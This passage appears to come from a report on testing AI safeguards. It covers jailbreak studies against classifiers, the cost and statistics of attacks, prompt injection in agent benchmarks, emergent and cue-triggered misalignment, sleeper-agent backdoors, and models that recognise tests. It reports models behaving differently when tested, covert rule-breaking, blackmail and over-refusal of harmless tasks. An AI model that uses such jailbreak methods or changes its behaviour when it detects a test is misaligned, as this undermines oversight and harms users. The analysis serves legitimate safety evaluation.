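The main weakness of this evidence is that the tested prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which no company could accept in a product. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, even though some used techniques absent from its training. But human testers spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so the version with an acceptable refusal rate did not undergo the most demanding test.

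Anthropic then opened a challenge with eight questions to the public. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams passed all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak and another used a borderline-universal one. The software developer Simon Willison had criticized the original contest for requiring a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the rule by saying that a novice needs reliable, detailed answers at every stage of a long process. That is a fair account of a novice's needs, but the other two winning teams used several separate jailbreaks, which could serve an attacker almost as well as a universal one.

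A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get past the earlier classifiers by splitting up a request or disguising the answer. The new classifiers judge the answer together with the question. To save computation, the final version first screens all traffic with a small activation detector, as the cyber classifier on Fable 5.1 does. Red teams attacked each version, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

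| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version withstood about 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, whereas testers had found four against the earlier generation, after an average of 27 hours. It also had a low refusal rate and needed about a thirtieth of the computation. The improvement in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table, because at the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.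 The table compares classifiers only with each other, so it doesn't show how much they help compared with having no classifier.

A safeguard's refusal rate can also be low across all traffic but much higher for people whose work resembles the forbidden material. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology after its update to reduce false alarms in biology.

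Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### The boundary-point result

An automated attack later defeated Constitutional Classifiers as well. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found universal jailbreaks when their only feedback on each attempt was whether the classifier had flagged the message. They tested these jailbreaks on harmful questions they had not used to find them, and scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained.

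AISI's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the average score against Constitutional Classifiers rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. The average was 75.6% against the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each search cost only a few hundred dollars in queries. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Thousands of hours of failed human attempts had therefore shown only that the classifiers were hard for those people to break in that time.

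The classifiers can still be useful against the people Anthropic designed them to stop, who have less skill, time and money. Developing the attack took months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The searches used 660,000 queries against Anthropic and 800,000 against OpenAI, from accounts exempt from bans. The companies would probably have banned an ordinary account that set off so many alarms. Both have since added measures against this particular attack.

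The many alarms also suggest a better defence. A classifier that checks each exchange separately treats the thousandth suspicious message like the first, so AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many messages. Jain and colleagues found some evidence for this in a much smaller experiment, where attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the target started afresh each time and in 31% when it could see the earlier attempts. A tester should therefore include account bans and monitoring in at least one version of the test, because they may be the part of the system that works best against a persistent attacker.

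### Are attackers with unlimited computing realistic?

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a lot of computing power to learn whether a defence works at all. One objection is that few real attackers have that much, and that a safeguard can prevent a lot of harm by making attacks slow and expensive, as locks and passwords do.

The researchers accept that a defence can work by making attacks require a lot of computation, as encryption does, but reply that breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has. A defence that a rented cluster of processors can break within a day doesn't offer comparable protection. A successful jailbreak is also just text, so attackers with less money can copy it from those with more.

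Their results also depend less on the assumption than the objection implies. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches typically took 14 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence, compared with 13 for the model with no defence. An ordinary person could make that many attempts in an afternoon, so the objection does not hold for these defences.

It is stronger against the boundary-point result, which took expertise, months of work and hundreds of thousands of flagged messages. Even in Nasr and colleagues' contest, a defence that someone eventually beat could make successful attacks much rarer. In the MELON challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. These rates are rough because participants differed in skill and effort, but a developer who claims only to slow down novices could reasonably cite the difference.

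A sensible approach is to test first without limits on the attacker, to find out whether a gap exists, and then with the budget, skills and account limits of the attacker named in the claim. If the claim holds only under those limits, the developer should publish them with the result.

### Why failed and successful attacks don't carry equal weight

One successful attack, checked by hand, proves that a defence has a gap, but a failed attack could mean either that there is no gap or that the tester didn't find it. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testing can never prove that a defence is robust, and testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

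How much a failure should reassure us depends on how good the attack is at finding gaps. Let g be the probability, before the test, that a safeguard has a gap, and let d be the probability that the attack would find it. If the attack fails, the probability of a gap becomes

g(1 − d) / [g(1 − d) + (1 − g)].

Suppose we set g at 80%, based on experience with earlier defences. People broke all 29 of the scenarios they shared with the automated search, so every scenario had a gap, and the search found 69% of these gaps. If we take this as d, a failed search lowers the probability of a gap from 80% to about 55%. The static attack found none of the gaps, so in this example d is zero and the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many times the safeguard passes.

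A successful attack doesn't show how often it would work or how many people could carry it out. It also doesn't show that the safeguard has no effect. PIGuard, for example, failed 71% of the time but still stopped attacks that succeeded on the model without it.

Testers rarely know d, but they can check that it isn't close to zero by running the same attack, with the same budget, on a safeguard that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new safeguard is no evidence of safety.

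## Turning attack results into rates, costs and error margins

Testers usually summarize an attack test as one success rate, which readers then compare with rates from other tests. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at rates of up to 88%. In Gray Swan's November 2026 results on biological misuse, 2.9% to 6.2% of attempts succeeded against three of the newest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two tests differed too much for this gap to show that safeguards had become many times stronger. Cisco's attackers had five turns of conversation to steer each model. Five independent tries at 6.2% would succeed at least once only 27% of the time, so extra tries can't explain the whole gap. But the tests also covered different models, and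 Cisco can't have used Gray Swan's requests, which are private.

### When two rates can be compared

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both tests count the same thing as a success, on the same kind of requests, after the same number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a parallel with medical trials, where nobody would call a new drug better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

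One published comparison tested two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The first, which only changed the settings for picking each next word, succeeded on 89% of requests. The second, a well-known automated search for attack strings, succeeded on 31%. But the experimenters sampled 392 responses per request for the first attack and used the most promising one, while they sampled only one for the second. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

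Chouldechova and colleagues also tried sending each harmful request unaltered, 50 times. For 83% of the requests, Llama 2 7B gave at least one response that was graded harmful. The requests came from Chu and colleagues, who had reported 88% for their best jailbreak on this model and under 60% for many of the others, with about 50 tries per request. Their figure for unaltered requests, 31%, came from one try per request. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak's inventor should have to show that it succeeds on more requests than sending them unaltered the same number of times.

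Some of those requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence that a model is dangerous. Two equally safe models can also get different success rates if the grader makes more errors on one model's responses than on the other's.

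### Repeated tries and tests that find nothing

As with a grader's false alarms, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, this gives 63% over 100 tries and 95% over 300. The 95% also tells us how to read a test that finds nothing. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 tries without a single break, so a tester who sees no successes in 300 tries can't rule out a rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. For n tries with no success, the highest rate that remains plausible is

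p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty clean tries leave room for a rate of nearly 10%, and 3,000 leave room for 0.1%.

Showing that a safety measure can withstand a persistent attacker takes a lot of testing. To claim that someone with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of success, a developer has to show that the success rate per try is below about 0.01%. That takes about 30,000 test attempts, all of which must fail.

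Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks report the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which can look reassuringly low. In November 2026 the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, and 2.3% and 3.3% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini 4 Neon's rate on biological weapons was 6.2%, close to the 5.7% given earlier for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards after about 50 attempts, and Neon's after about 12. The single-attempt rate is a fair way to rank models under one test, but it understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

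### When tries are not independent

Whenever some requests are easier than others, applying the average single-try success rate to every request overstates how many will succeed after repeated tries. For example, two systems might both have an average rate of 1%. On the first, every request has a 1% chance on each try, so 63% of requests succeed at least once in 100 tries. On the second, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, so only 1% succeed even after 100 tries.

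This unevenness explains what Chouldechova and colleagues found when they made a model's choice of words more random. The average success rate per try stayed near 20% until the most extreme settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance is often enough over that many tries.

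Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, as they did in Jain and colleagues' contests. Account bans make attackers do worse than it predicts, since an early failure can prevent later tries. Attempts in Gray Swan's public contests were far from independent. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. That averages over 1,200 messages per person, enough to make success practically certain if each message had an independent 2.8% chance. But only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model, with an average of 133 breaks each. Many participants probably sent far fewer messages than the average, while others presumably found something that worked and kept using it.

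Dependence also weakens a clean result. If a tester makes m tries at each request and the outcomes for the same request have a correlation of ρ, then n tries are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose the 300 clean tries were 30 tries at each of ten requests, with ρ = 0.5. They are worth about 19 independent tries, and the highest plausible rate rises from 1% to about 14%. The tester would have learned more from 300 different requests. And however many tries there are, the limit covers only the kind of attack the tester used.

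### The price of a universal jailbreak

A success rate doesn't measure the work that went into an attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the cost of that work. In July 2026 they compared four models using 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program randomly assembled 1,000 combinations of these techniques from more than 100 million possible, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

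The team tested each combination on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. It began with eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 others, and if at least half of those succeeded, it tried the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

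| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Chance can't account for the difference between Grok and Gemini. Random combinations jailbroke Grok 6% of the time (95% confidence interval about 5% to 8%) and Gemini 2% of the time (1.1% to 2.8%). But the attacker's experience mattered more than the choice between these two models. The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini.

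The costs in the table are averages, which the team calculated by dividing its spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks it found. The 63 jailbreaks for Grok cost about $3,700 in total. Each average depends partly on what the developer charges for using the model, which has nothing to do with safeguards. The team found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, but each Gemini jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much to find.

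An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and will stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues model such a person in an appendix. The attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker runs the combination on enough requests to make 103 in total, and accepts it if at least 75% succeed. (About 103 are needed to tell a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.) The expected cost is

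cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R.

Here c is the price of one query and s is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen. N is the number of combinations in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose a query costs two cents, the chance of passing the screen is 10%, and a pool of 1,000 combinations contains 20 that work and no near-duplicates. On average, the attacker uses 17.5 queries per combination and tries 50 combinations, at a total cost of $17.50.

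R is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all distinct, and it grows as they become variations on one idea. This assumes that ten variations amount to one weakness, which should be harder to find than ten separate ones. That assumption is debatable, because someone drawing at random from a fixed pool finds the first working jailbreak equally fast whether or not the working ones are similar. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten variations with one fix.

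By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Skipping the eight-request screen and running the long test on everything would cost an attacker five to eleven times as much. Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions in several ways, and the ranking of the models never changed.

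The ranking of domains is less stable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in its weakest domain, cyberattacks. That figure is a simple average, and by the appendix's method cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report doesn't support this claim. In the report, a jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, even with expert combinations.

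### A lower bound where the search found nothing

When the pool contains no working jailbreak, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with 3, using the rule of three. If the expected number of working jailbreaks in the pool were above 3, the chance of finding none would be below 5%. The resulting cost is more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain.

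The exact figure of $14,200 deserves little weight. By the formula, it should vary with each developer's prices and be much lower for an attacker who discards most combinations after eight requests than for one who always runs 103. Yet the report gives the same figure for both kinds of attacker, for both models in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. The automatic grader also missed a third of the successful answers in biology, so even a jailbreak that always worked might score about 67% there, which is below the threshold.

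The lower bound also applies only to a random search among fixed combinations. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which adapt to the target's behavior, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models. The boundary-point attack is dynamic, and once developed it cost only a few hundred dollars per search.

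Other tests confirm that finding no static jailbreak is only limited evidence of protection. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute developed one for cyberattacks in six hours. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security company Penligent, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, though OpenAI fixed the ones it learned of.

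Even if the $14,200 figure is accurate, an attacker might be able to afford it, since the novice in the example safety case from Clymer and colleagues could have almost $30,000. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and warns that the dollar figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The contrast between models is much better supported than any of the prices. Under nearly the same test, 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two.

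### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort in time instead of money. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the earlier system across requests about biological misuse. The expert needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak for the later system, roughly forty times the effort. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so recording only whether one exists would have shown no progress between the two.

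The fortyfold difference is between two systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work, Davies says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The Institute also found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack in a public contest. It attributes the improvements mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

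Davies calls time a rough metric. One reason it is rough is that it depends on the attacker's skill and access. OpenAI gave the Institute's testers access to unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer, and the Institute expects a novice to need far longer. The ten-minute figure, by contrast, covers only the time taken to apply a method that someone else had already worked out and published.

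Reporting cost and time alongside a success rate lets readers compare the attack with the attacker named in the developer's claim. A safeguard that fails after seven hours of expert work may be adequate against people who would give up in an afternoon, but a 3% success rate alone can't show whether it is. However, cost and time describe only the search for a jailbreak, and other people may then be able to use it without spending the same time or money. They also don't measure how much harm the answers would enable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating that covers more of this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

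### How quickly the figures go out of date

Developers change safeguards often, sometimes without releasing a new model. After the Institute reported its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates, and the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a configuration that users may never have used.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, shows how much such changes can matter. SecureBio's testers asked an early variant of the model, with the separate biology classifiers off, for help with evading screening, and it rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also without the classifiers, that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused every request from the start. The two variants without classifiers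 used the same underlying model, and SecureBio's final report came less than three weeks after it first got access.

A model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, even after release, so SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models by repeatedly running 542 biology prompts. Most of the scores were flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A tester who runs a model with a safeguard one month and without it the next could mistake such a change for the safeguard's effect, so both runs should take place on the same days.

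A new version of a model can also improve in one domain and get worse in others. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI's cost estimate depends on prices, so it falls by half if a company halves what it charges per query, even though the safeguards are as strong as before.

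Publishing a test like FAR.AI's may make it less useful for judging later models. The group shared its full findings with the companies before release and wants developers to build defences against the techniques it used. If they do, a later model's success in resisting the same combinations will mainly show that those defences work.

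## Testing in situations the safeguard was not built for

A model that resists every jailbreak in a published collection can still misbehave in a setting its developer never prepared it for. Safety training often consists of short chats, but people may use the finished model for hours at a time, in another language and with access to their files. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs or settings in actual use differ from those the developer built and tested a safeguard on. It can cause harm even without an attacker, because an ordinary request in an unfamiliar format may be enough.

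### Choosing what to change

A tester could vary almost anything, so it helps to start with the changes most likely to matter. If the model may have learned a bad behavior from particular training data, the tester can ask unrelated questions in the format of that data, or mention the data's topic. The tester can also give the model tools instead of only asking for text, translate the requests, make the task longer, and remove signs that the model is being tested.

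It's best to make one of these changes at a time and keep the underlying request the same. The tester also needs results without the safeguard in each setting, because the change may affect the unprotected model too. Suppose a safeguard lowers the rate of harmful responses from 40% to 5% in chat, but the rate with the safeguard is 35% when the model can use tools. If the unprotected model's rate with tools is 70%, the safeguard still prevents 35 harmful responses per hundred requests, as it did in chat, but the setting is more dangerous and needs further protection. If the unprotected model's rate with tools is 36%, the safeguard has almost stopped working.

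### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

In 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three fixes. The standard test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another model grades the answers. The fixes did well on this test, but misaligned answers returned when prompts resembled the training data.

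| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Giving a classroom reason for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

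To test dilution, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. It resembled the coding data but contained no harmful request. GPT-4o's rate on the standard test stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, so a developer who ran only that test could have failed to notice the bad training data.

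The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip. The model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

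Further training on harmless chats worked much better. The 0.41% in the table is about ten times the rate without the cue, but the difference is between roughly ten bad answers and one, each out of 2,400 (100 per question from each of three trained copies). The unmodified GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misbehaviour probably survived, but most developers would reasonably call this a success.

The last fix changes the apparent reason for the bad behaviour during training. If a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, writing it isn't malicious, so training on it should be less likely to make the model malicious in general. GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers when a question came with a similar classroom explanation. A copy trained on secure code gave almost none, so the explanation alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o showed the problem at a rate of only 0.3%.

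A related technique, inoculation prompting, had the least predictable results. It adds a fixed instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks requested. One dataset taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question had a certain format, and the model then identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question about its name. After inoculation, most copies of the model did this in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt during testing, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in some copies. When the researchers trained with a differently worded inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

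These experiments used small-scale fine-tuning, and some conditions closer to commercial training gave better results. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation instruction triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped.

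Dubiński and colleagues don't conclude that the fixes are useless. The fixes often eliminate misbehaviour when there is no cue and reduce it when there is one, so they lower the overall rate. If a share q of requests contains the cue, then

overall rate = q × (rate with cue) + (1 − q) × (rate without cue).

If q is 1%, GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code gives misaligned answers at most about 0.6% of the time overall. In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time without coding cues and 65% of the time with them, so its overall rate at the same q would be about 20%. The questions and cues differed somewhat between the experiments, but dilution clearly prevented a lot of misbehaviour. In a coding assistant, however, nearly every request might contain the cue, and the diluted model's rate could then approach 22%.

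The researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who doesn't know that the data is there would have to find the cue by luck. If one request in 10,000 contains the cue, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests has a 74% chance of missing it. A product that handles a million requests a day would still receive it about 100 times daily.

Removing such behaviour can also be hard. In the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. Dubiński and colleagues recount that this behaviour could survive safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The newer experiments show that a model can also acquire a trigger by accident, from a mixture of good and bad data.

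### From chat to tools

A study of Anthropic's training by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. The models had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. RLHF on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests with agents. The training helped somewhat on those tests too, but a developer who tested only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

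Training in chat sometimes does transfer to agents. For example, Anthropic later trained on chats about ethical dilemmas, which eliminated blackmail in its agentic misalignment tests. Developers can't assume that training will or won't transfer, so they have to run the test with tools.

Safety training can make an agent worse. Besides the model that deleted accounts after training against prompt injection, Li and Zhao cite results on harmless tasks. Models trained against prompt injection failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of these tasks, before they had read any outside material that could contain an attack. The original model failed at the first step of 3%. Mistaken refusals also do more harm in a long task, because the surrounding software keeps retrying and the model keeps refusing until the run times out. Timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%. A test with single messages would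 record one false refusal but not the failed task.

The software around the model may also matter. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 tasks in simulated workplaces and planted harmful instructions in files, e-mails or web pages. It graded what the agents did, because a model can refuse in words while its tool calls carry out the forbidden action. With OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.0% to 75.0% of the time against four other models.

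The success rate against Sonnet was 45.8% with a second framework and 48.6% with a third. Chance could explain differences of this size between two independent sets of 120 tasks, though comparing the results task by task would be more precise. With the third framework, Sonnet became more vulnerable to e-mails (62.5% instead of 45.0%) and slightly less vulnerable to instruction files. These figures are also rough, because there were only 40 tasks of each type. But testing a model with the framework its users will have takes little extra work and removes the doubt about whether the framework matters.

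Each of these tasks lasts 64 turns, and the agent does 45 turns of ordinary work before it meets the planted material. Wei and colleagues note that testers can shorten a task to ten turns, so they could measure the effect of length by running long and short versions of the same tasks. Comparing different tasks can't isolate that effect. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 give some reason to check it, since the system prompt made a bigger difference in long conversations about child safety than in single messages, although the topics differed too.

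### Other languages

Most research on safeguards uses English, and protection is often weaker in other languages. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) cites an earlier study in which translating harmful requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Fukui's own experiments suggest that an intervention that helps in one language can even do damage in another.

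Fukui simulated conversations in groups of ten agents and varied how many of them had safety instructions. An index combined several signs of unhealthy group behaviour. Giving the instructions to more agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The English result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), but the Japanese one is much less certain (p = 0.038).

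Fukui then extended the study to 16 languages. The instructions helped in eight of them and made no difference or did harm in the other eight. Telling agents to think as individuals also backfired, and the agents told to do so became the main source of the problems the intervention was meant to reduce. In a check on three model families, the instructions always helped in English, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

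Fukui relates the pattern to culture, particularly how far a society accepts unequal power. The evidence is weak, because the correlation of 0.47 across 16 languages could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The index also measures how simulated agents treat one another, not harm to users. The study therefore doesn't establish that safety instructions endanger Japanese speakers, but it does give developers a good reason to test a product with and without such instructions in every language it supports.

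### When the model recognizes the test

Real use is the hardest setting to reproduce, because a model may be able to tell it from a test. If a model recognizes a test in a share a of runs, then

measured rate = a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0,

where h1 is the rate of harmful behaviour when it recognizes the test and h0 the rate when it doesn't. Suppose these are 2% and 20%. If recognition rises from 20% to 80% of runs, the measured rate falls from 16.4% to 5.6%, even though the model is no safer in real use. Any training that makes a model better at recognizing tests can therefore look like a safeguard.

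In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied anti-scheming training, which was meant to stop models from taking covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became rarer, but the models also recognized tests more often. To separate the effect of this recognition from that of the training, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, adding or removing statements about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that these edits changed the rate of covert actions. Recognition therefore caused some of the behaviour in the tests, but the experiment can't measure exactly how much, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

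However, Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which similar edits had little or no effect on open models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) points out that the earlier studies it reviews, including this one, used only English.

### How to measure recognition

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

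The choice of questions and transcripts affected these scores. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. Every model also tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, so a tester who takes real conversations from one model and test transcripts from another may partly be measuring writing style. This makes it hard to build a realistic test from real conversations. One method is to delete the last reply in a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

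Asking a model whether it is being tested is meant to give an upper limit on how often it recognizes tests, since a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't notice one unprompted. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning gives a lower limit. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have thought that recognition was declining.

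A model's internal activations might reveal that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal in six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones fairly well. On individual prompts, however, the signal had almost no relation to whether the model said it was in a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the models a random signal did at least as well. Either the models often recognized tests without saying so, or the signal was measuring something else, such as the style of the prompt.

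To find out whether such tools work, a tester must already know when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a special character to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning the character or the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten simple detectors and two kinds of more elaborate tool on the model's activations. None consistently predicted the character better than chance.

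This model mostly reacted to obvious exam questions. It marked 99.7% of its answers on one multiple-choice test but only 5.0% on a set of harmful requests, so it may not be a good stand-in for a model that recognizes safety tests. But Donnelly and colleagues regard it as an easy case, and the tools still failed. At present, when such a tool finds nothing, we can't rule out that the model recognized the test without saying so.

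### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual method, steering, is to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being in a test, then add or subtract it while the model works. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), used steering on QwQ, an open reasoning model. On a sample of harmful requests, steering reduced the share of responses showing recognition from 22.9% to zero, and steering in the opposite direction raised it to 54.7%.

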